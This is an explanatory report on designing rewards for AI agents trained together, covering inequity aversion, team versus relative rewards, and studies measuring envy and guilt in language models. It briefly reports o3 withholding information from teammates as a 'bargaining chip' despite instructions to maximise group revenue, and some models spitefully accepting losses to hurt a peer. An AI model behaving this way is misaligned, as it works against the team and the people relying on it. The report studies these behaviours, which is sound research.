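# Reward design for trained AI agents that care about each other's payoffs

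## Agents, rewards and concern for others' payoffs

Reward design means choosing the number that a learning system is trained to increase. When several AI agents train together, the designer must also choose whether each agent's reward depends on its own results alone, on the whole team's results, or on how it did compared with the other agents. Employers make the same choice between piece rates, team bonuses and prizes for the best worker. Economists have proved a good deal about this choice for people who work for wages. The evidence for trained agents is mostly experimental, and much of it comes from small simulated worlds. Each theorem about workers needs a separate argument to show that it applies to neural networks.

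The best reward scheme depends partly on whether the agents care about each other's results. Here, an agent cares about another's results if they are part of the quantity its behaviour serves to increase, whether or not it feels anything. The designer may build this concern into an agent, or the agent may already have it.

### Payoff, reward and objective

Suppose one designer has two agents, A and B, with separate tasks. Each picks apples in its own orchard, and A's actions don't affect how many apples B can find. A picks 10 apples and B picks 6. These numbers are their payoffs, meaning what each agent's task yields before anyone applies a reward scheme.

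The reward is the number the designer's scheme then assigns. Suppose the designer pools the harvest and credits each agent with half. The payoffs are still 10 and 6, but both rewards are 8. The objective is the quantity that training pushes up, which is the reward plus any term for how others fare. If B's objective includes a penalty of one point for each apple A picked more than B, then B has a payoff of 6, a reward of 8 and an objective of 8 − 4 = 4.

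Hideshi Itoh's *Moral Hazard and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2003) analyses a similar case, in which an employer has two workers. Each worker has a separate project that succeeds or fails, and working hard makes success more likely but lowers the worker's utility. The project's outcome corresponds to the payoff, the wage to the reward, and the worker's utility, which depends on the wage, effort and any envy or guilt, to the objective. The employer sets only the wage, and the other parts of the objective come from the workers' own preferences. A designer of AI agents may be able to write the whole objective. The distinction between reward and concern is then only a matter of labelling, because the learning algorithm receives a single number. The distinction matters once an agent has concerns that the designer did not put there.

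It also matters what the agents compare. Itoh's workers compare their wages, whereas the agents trained in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) compare what the task has yielded to each of them. Under the pooled scheme, an agent that compares rewards finds no gap (8 against 8), while an agent that compares payoffs still finds a gap of 4. So a proof that equal pay removes envy among workers does not automatically hold for agents whose objective compares apples. Machine-learning papers blur this distinction by using "reward" both for the apples and for whatever the designer derives from them.

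### Individual, team, relative and rank rewards

An individual reward is the agent's own payoff. A team reward rises when the others do better, and a pure team reward gives every agent the same number, either the total (16) or the average (8). There are schemes in between. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of test environments, include one in which each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward, the retained share, and divides the remainder equally among the others. For n agents the formula is

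s · rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · Σ rⱼ

where rᵢ is the agent's own reward before sharing and the sum runs over everyone else. Setting s = 1 gives back the individual reward, and s = 1/n gives a pure team reward.

An agent's relative reward falls when other agents do better. The simplest version is the agent's own payoff minus the other agent's. A rank reward is a relative reward that depends only on the order of finish, as in a tournament with a prize of 1 for first place and 0 for second.

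| Scheme | A's reward (payoff 10) | B's reward (payoff 6) | A's reward if B picks 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Pure team (average) | 8 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Partly shared, s = 0.75 | 9 | 7 | 9.75 |
| Relative (own minus other's) | 4 | −4 | 1 |
| Rank (prize of 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the quickest way to tell the schemes apart. When B improves from 6 to 9, A gains under the team reward and loses under the relative one. Under the rank reward, A's reward doesn't change until B overtakes A. Itoh classifies wage contracts by the same test. A team contract pays a worker more if the colleague's project succeeds, and a relative performance contract pays more if it fails.

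### How a learning agent turns reward into behaviour

An agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later rewards discounted slightly. If the objective includes concern for others, the return sums that objective instead of the reward alone. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) gives the definitions for one agent and for many.

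A raw return of 8 is no guide to anything until one knows whether the usual return is 5 or 12. Most current methods therefore work with the advantage, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same situation:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s stands for the situation, not the retained share. Q is the expected return after taking action a in s, and V is the expected return over all the actions the policy might take in s. The update raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers that of actions with a negative advantage.

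For a language model, estimating V usually means training a second model of similar size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a substitute that needs less compute. The model being trained answers the same question many times (64 in that work), and a scorer gives each answer a reward. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets that same advantage. This is called group-relative advantage. The group is a set of attempts at one question, not a set of agents, so an agent trained this way competes with its teammates only if the reward makes it do so.

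Teams of language-model agents can also be trained on a shared reward. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), the whole team attempts a task several times. Each attempt gets one score, which is normalised and given to every agent that contributed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) likewise trains every agent on one collective advantage, without crediting agents individually.

The two orchards show what this costs. Suppose the designer runs the pair four times under a pure team reward equal to the total.

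| Run | A picks | B picks | Total | Total minus average (13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 12 | −1 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 14 | +1 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 16 | +3 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 10 | −3 |

In run 1, A picks well, but the update discourages its choice because B did badly. In run 2, A picks poorly and the update encourages its choice. Dividing by the standard deviation, about 2.2, changes the size of the signal but not its sign. Averaged over the four runs, the signal is right. A's two good runs average +1 and its two poor ones −1, exactly what an individual reward would have given before scaling. But in each run the signal also depends on B's luck. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which agent's action, and which moment, caused a result. Hughes and colleagues warn that under a shared reward this problem gets worse as the number of agents grows. It is less clear how much it hurts in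 practice. *Avalon-M1* cites work on StarCraft, a video game, in which agents that learned from the team reward alone did as well as agents with elaborate methods for dividing the credit.

In the orchards, the noise that a team reward adds brings no benefit, because A cannot help B. A team reward is worth the added noise when agents can affect one another.

### Envy, guilt, status and goodwill

The standard formula for concern about others comes from *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, by Fehr and Schmidt (1999). For two people with payoffs xᵢ and xⱼ, person i's utility is

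Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

At most one of the two penalties applies at a time. Agent i loses α (the envy weight) in utility for each unit it is behind, and β (the guilt weight) for each unit it is ahead. An agent with both weights positive is inequity averse. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, if agent A has 10 apples and agent B has 6, A's utility is 10 − 0.25 × 4 = 9 and B's is 6 − 1 × 4 = 2.

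To fit the weights to people, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that β is no larger than α, citing evidence that being behind bothers people more than being ahead. They also kept β below 1. At β = 0.5, a person who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other, since the gift closes the gap by two dollars. At β = 1, the person would be willing to throw a dollar away just to reduce the lead, which they thought very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone who is behind will give up one dollar to destroy (1 + α)/α dollars of the other's, which is 2 dollars at α = 1 and 1.25 at α = 4. Envy can therefore produce spite, the willingness to accept a loss in order to impose a larger one, without any separate taste for harm.

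They also ruled out negative β, which describes people who enjoy being ahead. They believed such people exist, but found that they had almost no effect on the outcomes of the experiments under study. Itoh allowed negative β again, following earlier work by William Neilson and Jill Stowe, because such people can matter a great deal in an employment contract. A positive α with a negative β describes status seeking. A designer can ignore all these limits and set α and β to any number.

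A prosocial weight is simpler because the agent adds a fixed fraction of the other's payoff to its own, regardless of who is ahead. With a weight of 0.5, A's utility is 10 + 3 = 13 and B's is 6 + 5 = 11. The table shows the utilities for each type under individual rewards, where each agent's reward equals its payoff, so it makes no difference which one the agents compare.

| Type of agent | A (ahead, 10) | B (behind, 6) | Value of one more apple to A | Value of one more apple to B |
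|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concern | 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Inequity averse (α = 1, β = 0.25) | 9 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Status seeking (α = 1, β = −0.25) | 11 | 2 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Prosocial (weight 0.5) | 13 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

For training, the last two columns matter more than the first two, because an advantage depends on differences in utility, not on its level. The prosocial agents have the highest utilities in the table, but they have no more incentive to pick an apple than agents with no concern for others. Their concern changes their behaviour only where they can help each other. Envy and guilt affect the incentive to pick even when the agents are in separate orchards. The agent that is behind has twice the usual incentive, and an inequity-averse agent that is ahead has a quarter less than usual. A status seeker has extra incentive in both positions.

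A partly shared reward can also be written as a prosocial weight. With s = 0.75, agent A receives 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6, which equals 0.75 × (10 + 6/3). Apart from the scale, that is a prosocial weight of one third. If the designer controls the whole objective, both give the same training signal.

With more than two agents, each compares itself with every other, and the formula divides the penalties by the number of comparisons:

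Uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

The division keeps the strength of the concern independent of group size. Suppose there is a third agent, C, with a payoff of 2, and all three agents have the inequity-averse weights from the table. A's utility is 10 − 0.125 × (4 + 8) = 8.5. B is behind A and ahead of C, so its utility is 6 − 0.5 × 4 − 0.125 × 4 = 3.5. C is behind both, so its utility is 2 − 0.5 × (8 + 4) = −4. The gap between A and C does not affect B's utility because the model includes only inequality between an agent and each of the others.

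Guo and colleagues also use social value orientation, a measure from psychology that resembles a prosocial weight but behaves differently. They convert the ratio of the others' average reward to the agent's own into an angle, and penalise the agent for deviating from a target angle. In the example, A's angle is about 31 degrees and B's is about 59. A target of 45 degrees means equality, so an agent with that target loses utility when it earns more or less than the others' average, much as an inequity-averse agent does. A target of 90 degrees means altruism, but the agent can also approach it by earning less. In the apple-harvesting games, some agents trained this way left apples on the ground for others, and the group's total fell.

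### Social dilemmas, Cleanup and Harvest

Unlike agents in separate orchards, agents in a social dilemma have conflicting interests, because each gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if all do so. In the prisoner's dilemma that Guo and colleagues build into one of their environments, two agents that both cooperate get 3 each, and two that both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the cooperator gets −1. An agent rewarded only for its own payoff therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

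A pure team reward removes the temptation to defect. The average payoff is 3 with two cooperators, 2 with one and 1 with none, so each agent gains by cooperating. A relative reward strengthens that temptation, since a lone defector finishes 6 ahead. Guilt can remove it, but only when the other agent cooperates. Defecting on a cooperator is worth 5 − 6β, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation once the guilt weight β exceeds one third, so two such agents can sustain cooperation. Against a defector, guilt has no effect and envy makes cooperating even worse.

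Hughes and colleagues extend the definition to any number of agents. Rc(k) and Rd(k) are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when k agents cooperate. Universal cooperation must pay better than universal defection and better than being a cooperator exploited by defectors. There must also be at least one of two incentives to defect, fear or greed. Under fear, Rd(k) exceeds Rc(k) when k is small, so cooperating among defectors pays less than defecting. Under greed, Rd(k) exceeds Rc(k) when k is large, so exploiting cooperators pays better than joining them.

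Research on trained agents repeatedly uses two grid games that meet this definition. In both, agents move around a two-dimensional map, see only the area near them, and earn a reward of 1 for each apple.

In Cleanup (also written "Clean Up"), apples grow in a field some way from a river. Waste builds up in the river and slows the apples' growth, and once it covers 40 per cent of the river, no apples grow. Agents can clean up the waste, but cleaning gives no reward and takes time they could spend collecting apples. In Hughes and colleagues' version, five agents start with the river already past this limit, so no apples grow until some of the waste is cleaned up. This is a public goods dilemma, in which individuals must give up reward to provide something that everyone shares.

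Harvest is a commons dilemma, in which individuals must hold back from using up a shared resource. An apple is more likely to regrow when more apples remain nearby. Hughes and colleagues set the chance per time step at 5 per cent with three or more apples nearby, 2 per cent with two, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none. If the agents strip a patch bare, it never recovers, so they must leave some apples unpicked.

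In this version, both games include a beam with which one agent can fine another, which takes 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Selfish behavior in both games is rewarded immediately and does its damage later, so an agent has to connect its actions with distant consequences and separate its own effect from everyone else's. Guo and colleagues found greed in Cleanup, where at least three agents had to clean before apples grew and the others could then benefit without cleaning. They found fear in Harvest, where one defector on an open map was enough to severely harm the rest. In their version of Cleanup, agents trained on individual rewards had a group return of zero, compared with about 970 under a common reward.

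Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable because the parameters vary. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) uses seven agents in each game, and the apples in Guo and colleagues' version of Harvest regrow at half the speed or less.

### Where the question came from

Economists began studying how to pay groups of workers around 1980. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, proved that for workers who are indifferent to risk, pay by rank can be as efficient as pay by output. By the time of Rosen (1985), *Prizes and Incentives in Elimination Tournaments*, there were at least seven papers on pay by rank or relative performance, including Bengt Holmström's 1982 work on teams. The workers in this theory cared only about themselves. Experimenters repeatedly found people in laboratory games who did not, and from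 1999 models such as Fehr and Schmidt's gave economists a tractable way to describe them. Within a few years, economists were studying contracts for such workers. Some analysed tournaments among inequity-averse workers, and Itoh (2003) presented a model in which even a slight concern for a colleague's pay changes which contract is best. Machine learning researchers came to the subject separately. In 2017, as Du and colleagues recount, researchers extended social dilemmas from simple game tables to agents that learn complex behaviour in space and time. A year later, Hughes and colleagues put the Fehr–Schmidt utility into the objective of deep reinforcement learners. Designers now face the question again with teams of language models, and they have not settled on one answer. *Avalon-M1* uses only the team result, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, another 2026 system, adds a bonus for collaboration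 and a penalty for delay.

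## Measuring what agents already care about

An agent built on a language model has habits that nobody wrote into its reward, unlike a learner that starts from random weights, whose only concerns are those in its objective. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, attribute these habits to the human-written text that models learn from and to later training on human feedback, which favours polite and helpful answers. Such an agent may share when sharing does not raise its reward, or withhold help when helping would not lower its reward. A designer should therefore estimate the agent's α and β before choosing a reward scheme.

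### Recovering α and β from choices

Economists estimate envy with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers part of a fixed sum, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the sum is 10 apples and the proposer offers 2. Accepting leaves the responder 6 behind, with a utility of 2 − 6α, while rejecting gives 0. A responder who rejects therefore has an α above 1/3. If the same responder accepts an offer of 3, then 3 − 4α is at least 0, so α is at most 0.75. Together the two choices place α between 0.33 and 0.75, and offers in smaller steps would narrow the range. If m is the smallest share of the sum that the responder will accept, then

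α = m / (1 − 2m)

The dictator game measures guilt. One agent divides the sum and the other has no say. If the dictator gives away g of the 10 apples, and g is no more than 5, its utility is

(10 − g) − β(10 − 2g) = 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g

Each apple the dictator gives away changes its utility by 2β − 1. With β = 0.4, the dictator does best by keeping everything, which is worth 6, while an equal split is worth 5. With β = 0.6, keeping everything is worth only 4, so the dictator gives half. As *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) points out, the formula predicts gifts of either nothing or half. A single split therefore shows only whether β is above or below one half.

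A series of choices can measure β more precisely. In each one, the agent chooses between 10 apples for itself with none for the other agent, and x apples each, where x varies from choice to choice. It is indifferent when 10 − 10β = x. An agent that accepts the equal division at x = 7 but refuses it at x = 6 has a β between 0.3 and 0.4. An agent that refuses even 11 apples each gives up an apple to stay ahead, so its β is below −0.1.

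A prosocial agent would also accept the equal division at some point, so choices from the menu don't distinguish goodwill from guilt. To separate them, the designer can offer choices where the agent never gets more than the other and can raise the other's payoff without changing its own. For example, the agent could choose between 5 each and 5 for itself with 8 for the other. A prosocial agent picks the option that gives the other 8, and an envious one picks 5 each.

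### Estimates from bargaining games

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, ran the ultimatum game on Gemma-7B, a small open model from Google. The sums ranged from 2 to 10, and the model played each configuration 100 times. They estimated α from the lowest offer that the model accepted more than half the time, and β from its average offer. This gave α ≈ 0.454 and β ≈ 0.542. For people they give 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β, so α is usually the larger of the two in people but was the smaller in Gemma.

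I̶t is doubtful that either number measures what it should.

Gemma accepted almost any positive offer. An agent that accepts 1 apple out of 10 has an α of at most 0.125, but we can't tell from the game how far below 0.125 it is, because offers are in whole apples. β is hard to measure from offers because a proposer with no guilt will still offer a lot if it expects the responder to reject a low offer.

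That expectation seems to affect offers. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) had six models play both roles with sums from $10 to $10,000. When the models explained generous offers, they mostly cited the risk of rejection. The last column below applies the formula for α to the average minimum share each model said it would accept.

| Model | Average offer | Average minimum share | Implied α |
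|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

A small change in Mistral's minimum share would change its estimated α a lot, because α rises very steeply as the minimum share approaches one half. Even so, the estimates vary too much between models for one model's α to be a guide to another's.

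Gemma 3 27B shows why a designer should run both games. It offered 23 per cent on average in the ultimatum game, but Cook and colleagues found that it gave nothing in the dictator game, where nobody can reject. Its ultimatum offers therefore look like caution about rejection, with β below one half. But Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) found in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* that only five of ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

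Cook and colleagues also fitted the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the dictator-game choices of nine models. Their α is this report's β and vice versa, and they give the weights as logarithms. After conversion, β runs from about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight of the models and is 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. The human averages they cite are between 0.4 and 0.5 for both weights.

The exact fitted values are not very reliable, because the fit estimates three numbers per model (α, β and a noise level λ) while the choice probabilities depend on only two ratios, (2β − 1)/λ and (1 + 2α)/λ. For the model OLMo 2, the reported values (β = 3.7, α = 1.1, λ = 0.37) predict the same choices as β = 2.2, α = 0.36 and λ = 0.20. Still, the choices are enough to tell that β is above one half for eight models and below it for Maverick.

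### Choices made ahead and behind

Agents that train together will often know who is winning. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that knowledge changes what a model chooses. Each of eight models picked one of four ways to allocate points between itself and a peer. The experimenters then told the model that it was ahead or behind, by a little or a lot, and let it change its choice. Finally, they showed it a choice that the peer had supposedly made and let it change its own choice again.

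The table gives one of their three sets of options, with the utility of each option for the types of agent introduced earlier.

| Option | Own points | Peer's points | No concern | Inequity averse (α = 1, β = 0.25) | Status seeking (α = 1, β = −0.25) | Prosocial (weight 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8.5 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
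| D | −3 | −5 | −3 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −5.5 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B at every turn, whatever they learned about their standing. Mistral Small 3.2, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues class as the most cooperative model, also reliably chose B and explained it as fair and mutually beneficial. Yet B gives the chooser 1 point less than A and the peer 5 points less, and it has the higher utility under the Fehr–Schmidt formula only when α exceeds β by more than one half. Inequity-averse agents and status seekers can both meet that condition, so we can't tell them apart by their choice of B.

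Llama 4 Maverick behaved the most enviously. It began defensively and became more aggressive when told it was behind. With another set of options, it accepted losses to make the peer lose more. This fits the low guilt weight that Cook and colleagues found for the same model. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash adjusted to the peer's choice, weighing their own points against the gap between their points and the peer's.

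One model's choice doesn't fit the formula. Qwen3-30B switched from A to C after seeing an aggressive move by its peer, giving up 4 points to reduce the peer's payoff by 8. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this spite. But B would have given Qwen the same lead and 3 more points than C, so no values of α and β can make C the better choice. Either Qwen was acting on the peer's loss rather than on its own lead, or it made a mistake.

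The study's summary scores are less useful than the models' choices. Its formula for self-interest, for instance, gives a higher score to a model that takes fewer points. The questionnaires are also a poor substitute for those choices. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the most openly hostile replies about being outperformed, but Maverick played more destructively.

Costly punishment can also be evidence of spite, because the punisher pays to reduce someone else's payoff. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), which covers eleven models, agents bought punishment in a median of 97 per cent of runs. The option to punish raises contributions to a common pool in human experiments, but it lowered the agents' final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by up to 53 per cent of what an agent had to spend. Contributions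 fell most in the models that spent most on punishment. The spending alone doesn't show whether an agent was punishing free riders or trying to reduce the payoff of anyone who was ahead.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

An agent that puts only 2 of its 10 tokens into a common pool may care little about its partner, but it may also have looked only one round ahead, repeated its last move out of habit, or made a mistake. A method that assumes the agent always chooses optimally will count all of these as selfishness.

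Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate the preferences and the errors together. Their October 2026 study has some of the newest estimates, for Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Leaving out a term for the environment, they write an agent's utility as

θₘ[(1 − θₐ)X + θₐY] − θₑ|X − Y|

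where X is the agent's own payoff and Y its partner's. The altruism parameter θₐ is the share of the weight on payoffs that goes to the partner, and θₑ is the weight on inequality. A second set of parameters covers how consistently the agent picks the better action, how far it plans, how much it discounts the future, how often it repeats itself and how often it chooses at random. The fitting procedure looks for the combination that makes the observed choices most likely.

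To tell the two sets apart, Abels and colleagues varied the situation and repeated it. Each model played three social dilemmas with a partner whose rule it knew, in 500 scenarios per game. It played 100 of those scenarios ten times each, to show how much its choices vary when the scenario stays the same. They also checked that the method can recover a strong preference by instructing the models to follow particular ones. The average estimate of θₐ in the games was 0.05 for agents told to disregard the partner's payoff and 0.93 for agents told to care only about it.

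Without such instructions, the models' measured concern for the other player's payoff depended on the type of task. In one-off allocation tasks of the kind economists use, all three models weighted the two payoffs about equally, with θₐ near one half, but in all three games θₐ was close to zero. The difference remained in the final round, when there were no future rounds to plan for, so short-sightedness can't explain all of it. Models fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others. These results are a good reason to measure concern in a game that resembles the agents' eventual task.

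The inequality weight was near zero in both settings, whereas Cook and colleagues reported large guilt weights. The two results may still be compatible. An agent that weights both payoffs equally doesn't mind how a fixed sum is divided, so even a slight dislike of inequality is enough to make it split the sum in half.

The formula can't represent a status seeker, because it penalises being ahead and being behind equally and θₐ can't be negative. For example, a status seeker with α = 0.5 and β = −0.5 has the utility 1.5X − 0.5Y, which falls as the partner gains. The formula's closest fit is θₐ = 0 and θₑ = 0, which describes an agent with no concern for others. The estimates of zero altruism therefore don't show whether these models are indifferent to their partners or prefer to come out ahead of them.

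### Help that costs the helper nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) uses a setup closer to a working team. Ten copies of one model each hold different pieces of information and need pieces from the others to complete tasks worth $10,000 each. Sending a piece costs nothing, and the sender keeps its copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, but an agent earns revenue of its own only from the tasks it submits. If all ten agents played perfectly, they would complete about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

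To find out why teams fell short, the experimenters automated one side of the exchange at a time. When the system answered every request, o3, an OpenAI model, reached 95 per cent of the maximum. When the system made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached 15 per cent because it didn't share, even though it could do the work.

They then tried two changes related to envy. One hid the peers' revenues, and the other paid the sender a $1,000 bonus per piece, a tenth of a task's value. The last two columns show the change in completed tasks relative to each model's baseline.

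| Model | Baseline, % of maximum | Peers' revenues hidden | Sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9 | +0.5% | +1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7 | −15.0% | −4.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4 | +29.4% | +19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8 | +26.2% | +46.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6 | +48.8% | +74.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5 | +3.5% | +9.6% |
| o3 | 16.9 | +22.1% | +190.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8 | +113.6% | +20.3% |

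Hiding revenues helped five models considerably, which is what we would expect if comparing revenues made them withhold. However, the same change also removed public system messages and the agents' memory of their own earlier reasoning, so hiding revenues may not have caused the improvement. GPT-4.1-mini gained the most, but still reached only about 12 per cent of the maximum. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse after the change, possibly because it had been using the public information to coordinate.

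The bonus worked best on o3, which went from 17 to about 49 per cent of the maximum. The bonus is large enough to overcome moderate envy as well as indifference, so this increase doesn't show that o3 had been merely indifferent. Suppose an agent with α = 0.5 is behind a peer in a group of ten, and its message completes that peer's task. By the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the agent loses 0.5/9 × 10,000, or about 556, which is less than the 1,000 it earns.

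o3's written reasoning points to a third explanation. About 39 per cent of its private notes contained explicit talk of withholding or bargaining, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it had nothing to gain by bargaining. Spelling out the best procedure, with no bonus, raised its output by 83 per cent. Much of what looks like rivalry may be a misreading of the game, which a designer can correct with clearer instructions.

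The evidence of withholding is weaker for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini. Both completed fewer than half as many tasks when the system made their requests for them as when they made their own. An agent that refused to share should not do worse because others ask more often, so the extra requests may have disrupted these models.

### Framing, option order and further training

Small changes in a prompt can matter more than the choice of model. In Cook and colleagues' dictator game, Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1 per cent when advising a player but gave about 45 per cent when it was the player. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92 per cent of $10 when playing for itself and about 20 per cent when playing for a person. As a responder, Llama 3.2 3B demanded at least half, except when it played for itself against another AI, when it accepted almost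 anything. A designer whose agents will work with other AI agents should therefore test them with AI partners, in the role they will have.

Models also recognise famous experiments. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified an offer in the dictator game by saying that people commonly accept 40 to 50 per cent, a finding from the ultimatum game. One remedy is to change the story while keeping the actions and payoffs the same, as *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) does for six kinds of game. If the estimate of α changes with the story, it reflects the model's response to that story more than a general concern for others' payoffs.

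The order of the options can also affect the measurements. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tested twelve models on choices between risky investments. The models ranked the investments consistently, but the strength of their preferences shifted when an option moved to another position or when a clearly worse third option appeared. The study did not test envy or guilt, but α and β also measure strength of preference, so similar shifts would distort them. Shuffling the options and averaging the results is a simple precaution.

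It is much less certain that any of these measurements predicts behaviour under training. The bargaining, envy and collaboration studies all tested models as their developers had released them. Economists can treat α as fixed because an envious worker stays envious after signing a contract. In a language model, α describes current behaviour, which training changes. Under the group-relative method described earlier, the update depends only on the reward, so the model's initial envy affects which actions it tries but not how they are scored.

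This suggests that a disposition will last longest where the reward doesn't depend on it. In Yadav and colleagues' task, an individual reward would put little pressure on an agent to stop withholding, because sending doesn't change its own revenue. A pure team reward would favour sending and should gradually train the withholding away. Both predictions are inferred from how the update works, and a designer can check them by repeating the same measurements at intervals during training.

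## Writing concern for others into an agent's objective

Training can weaken or remove an agent's concern for others if the reward does not support it. Including the concern in the objective makes it more likely to last, because every update then reinforces it. The designer writes a formula for the concern and adds its value to each agent's reward at every step. Nearly all the evidence about which formula to use comes from agents trained from random weights in small games such as Cleanup and Harvest.

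### The decaying running sum

The Fehr–Schmidt formula takes one final payoff per person. In Harvest, an agent instead receives a stream of small payoffs over 1,000 steps, and two agents rarely pick an apple at the same moment. If A picks an apple at step 1 and B picks one at step 2, a step-by-step comparison puts A ahead at step 1 and behind at step 2, although they have done equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running sums that fade with time:

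eᵢ(t) = γλ · eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here rᵢ(t) is what the task yields agent i at step t, γ is the discount factor and λ is a number the designer chooses. The product γλ is below 1 and sets how fast old payoffs fade. At each step the agent's objective is

uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The formula in the original paper has a misprint in its guilt term, which compares agent j with itself. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct term.

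The table follows A and B for three steps with γλ = 0.9, α = 5 and β = 0.05.

| Step | A picks | B picks | A's running sum | B's running sum | A's objective | B's objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.95 | 0 − 5 × 1 = −5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 − 5 × 0.1 = −0.5 | 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.995 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 − 5 × 0.09 = −0.45 | 0 − 0.05 × 0.09 = −0.0045 |

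Comparing only step 2's payoffs would have given A an envy penalty of 5 instead of 0.5. At step 3 nobody picks anything, but A still receives a penalty because the gap remains. The penalty repeats at every step until the gap closes or fades.

This makes the weights much stronger than they look. An apple picked by an agent that is already ahead adds 1 to its lead now, 0.9 at the next step, 0.81 at the one after, and about 10 in total. With β = 0.05, the guilt from that apple adds up to 0.5, half of what the apple is worth. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Neither number is comparable with the weights economists estimate from a single choice.

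### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents and tested guilt and envy separately. Each agent could see the map around it and everyone's running sum of rewards. Agents with no concern for others failed to cooperate in either of the two games.

Guilt helped most in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two learned to clean large amounts of waste consistently, and the group's total return rose well above that of the selfish agents. A guilty agent that eats while others go without receives a penalty at every step. It soon learns by trial and error that cleaning shrinks the penalty fastest, since cleaning makes apples grow for the others. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because an envious agent can fine whoever is ahead, but this does not make cleaning more attractive.

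The method needs many guilty agents, and a simplified calculation in the paper's appendix suggests why. Suppose that in the short run a cooperator gets c and a defector gets d, which is larger, and that a defector's guilt depends on its lead over the group's average. With x cooperators among n agents, that lead is (d − c)x/n, so a guilty defector's utility is

d − β(d − c)x/n

This falls below c only when x/n is greater than 1/β, where β is the total guilt a lead causes, not the penalty for one step. If β is 2, cooperating is worthwhile only when more than half the group cooperates. When few agents cooperate, a defector is barely ahead of the average, so guilt reduces its reward only slightly. The others can easily exploit a lone guilty agent that cleans anyway.

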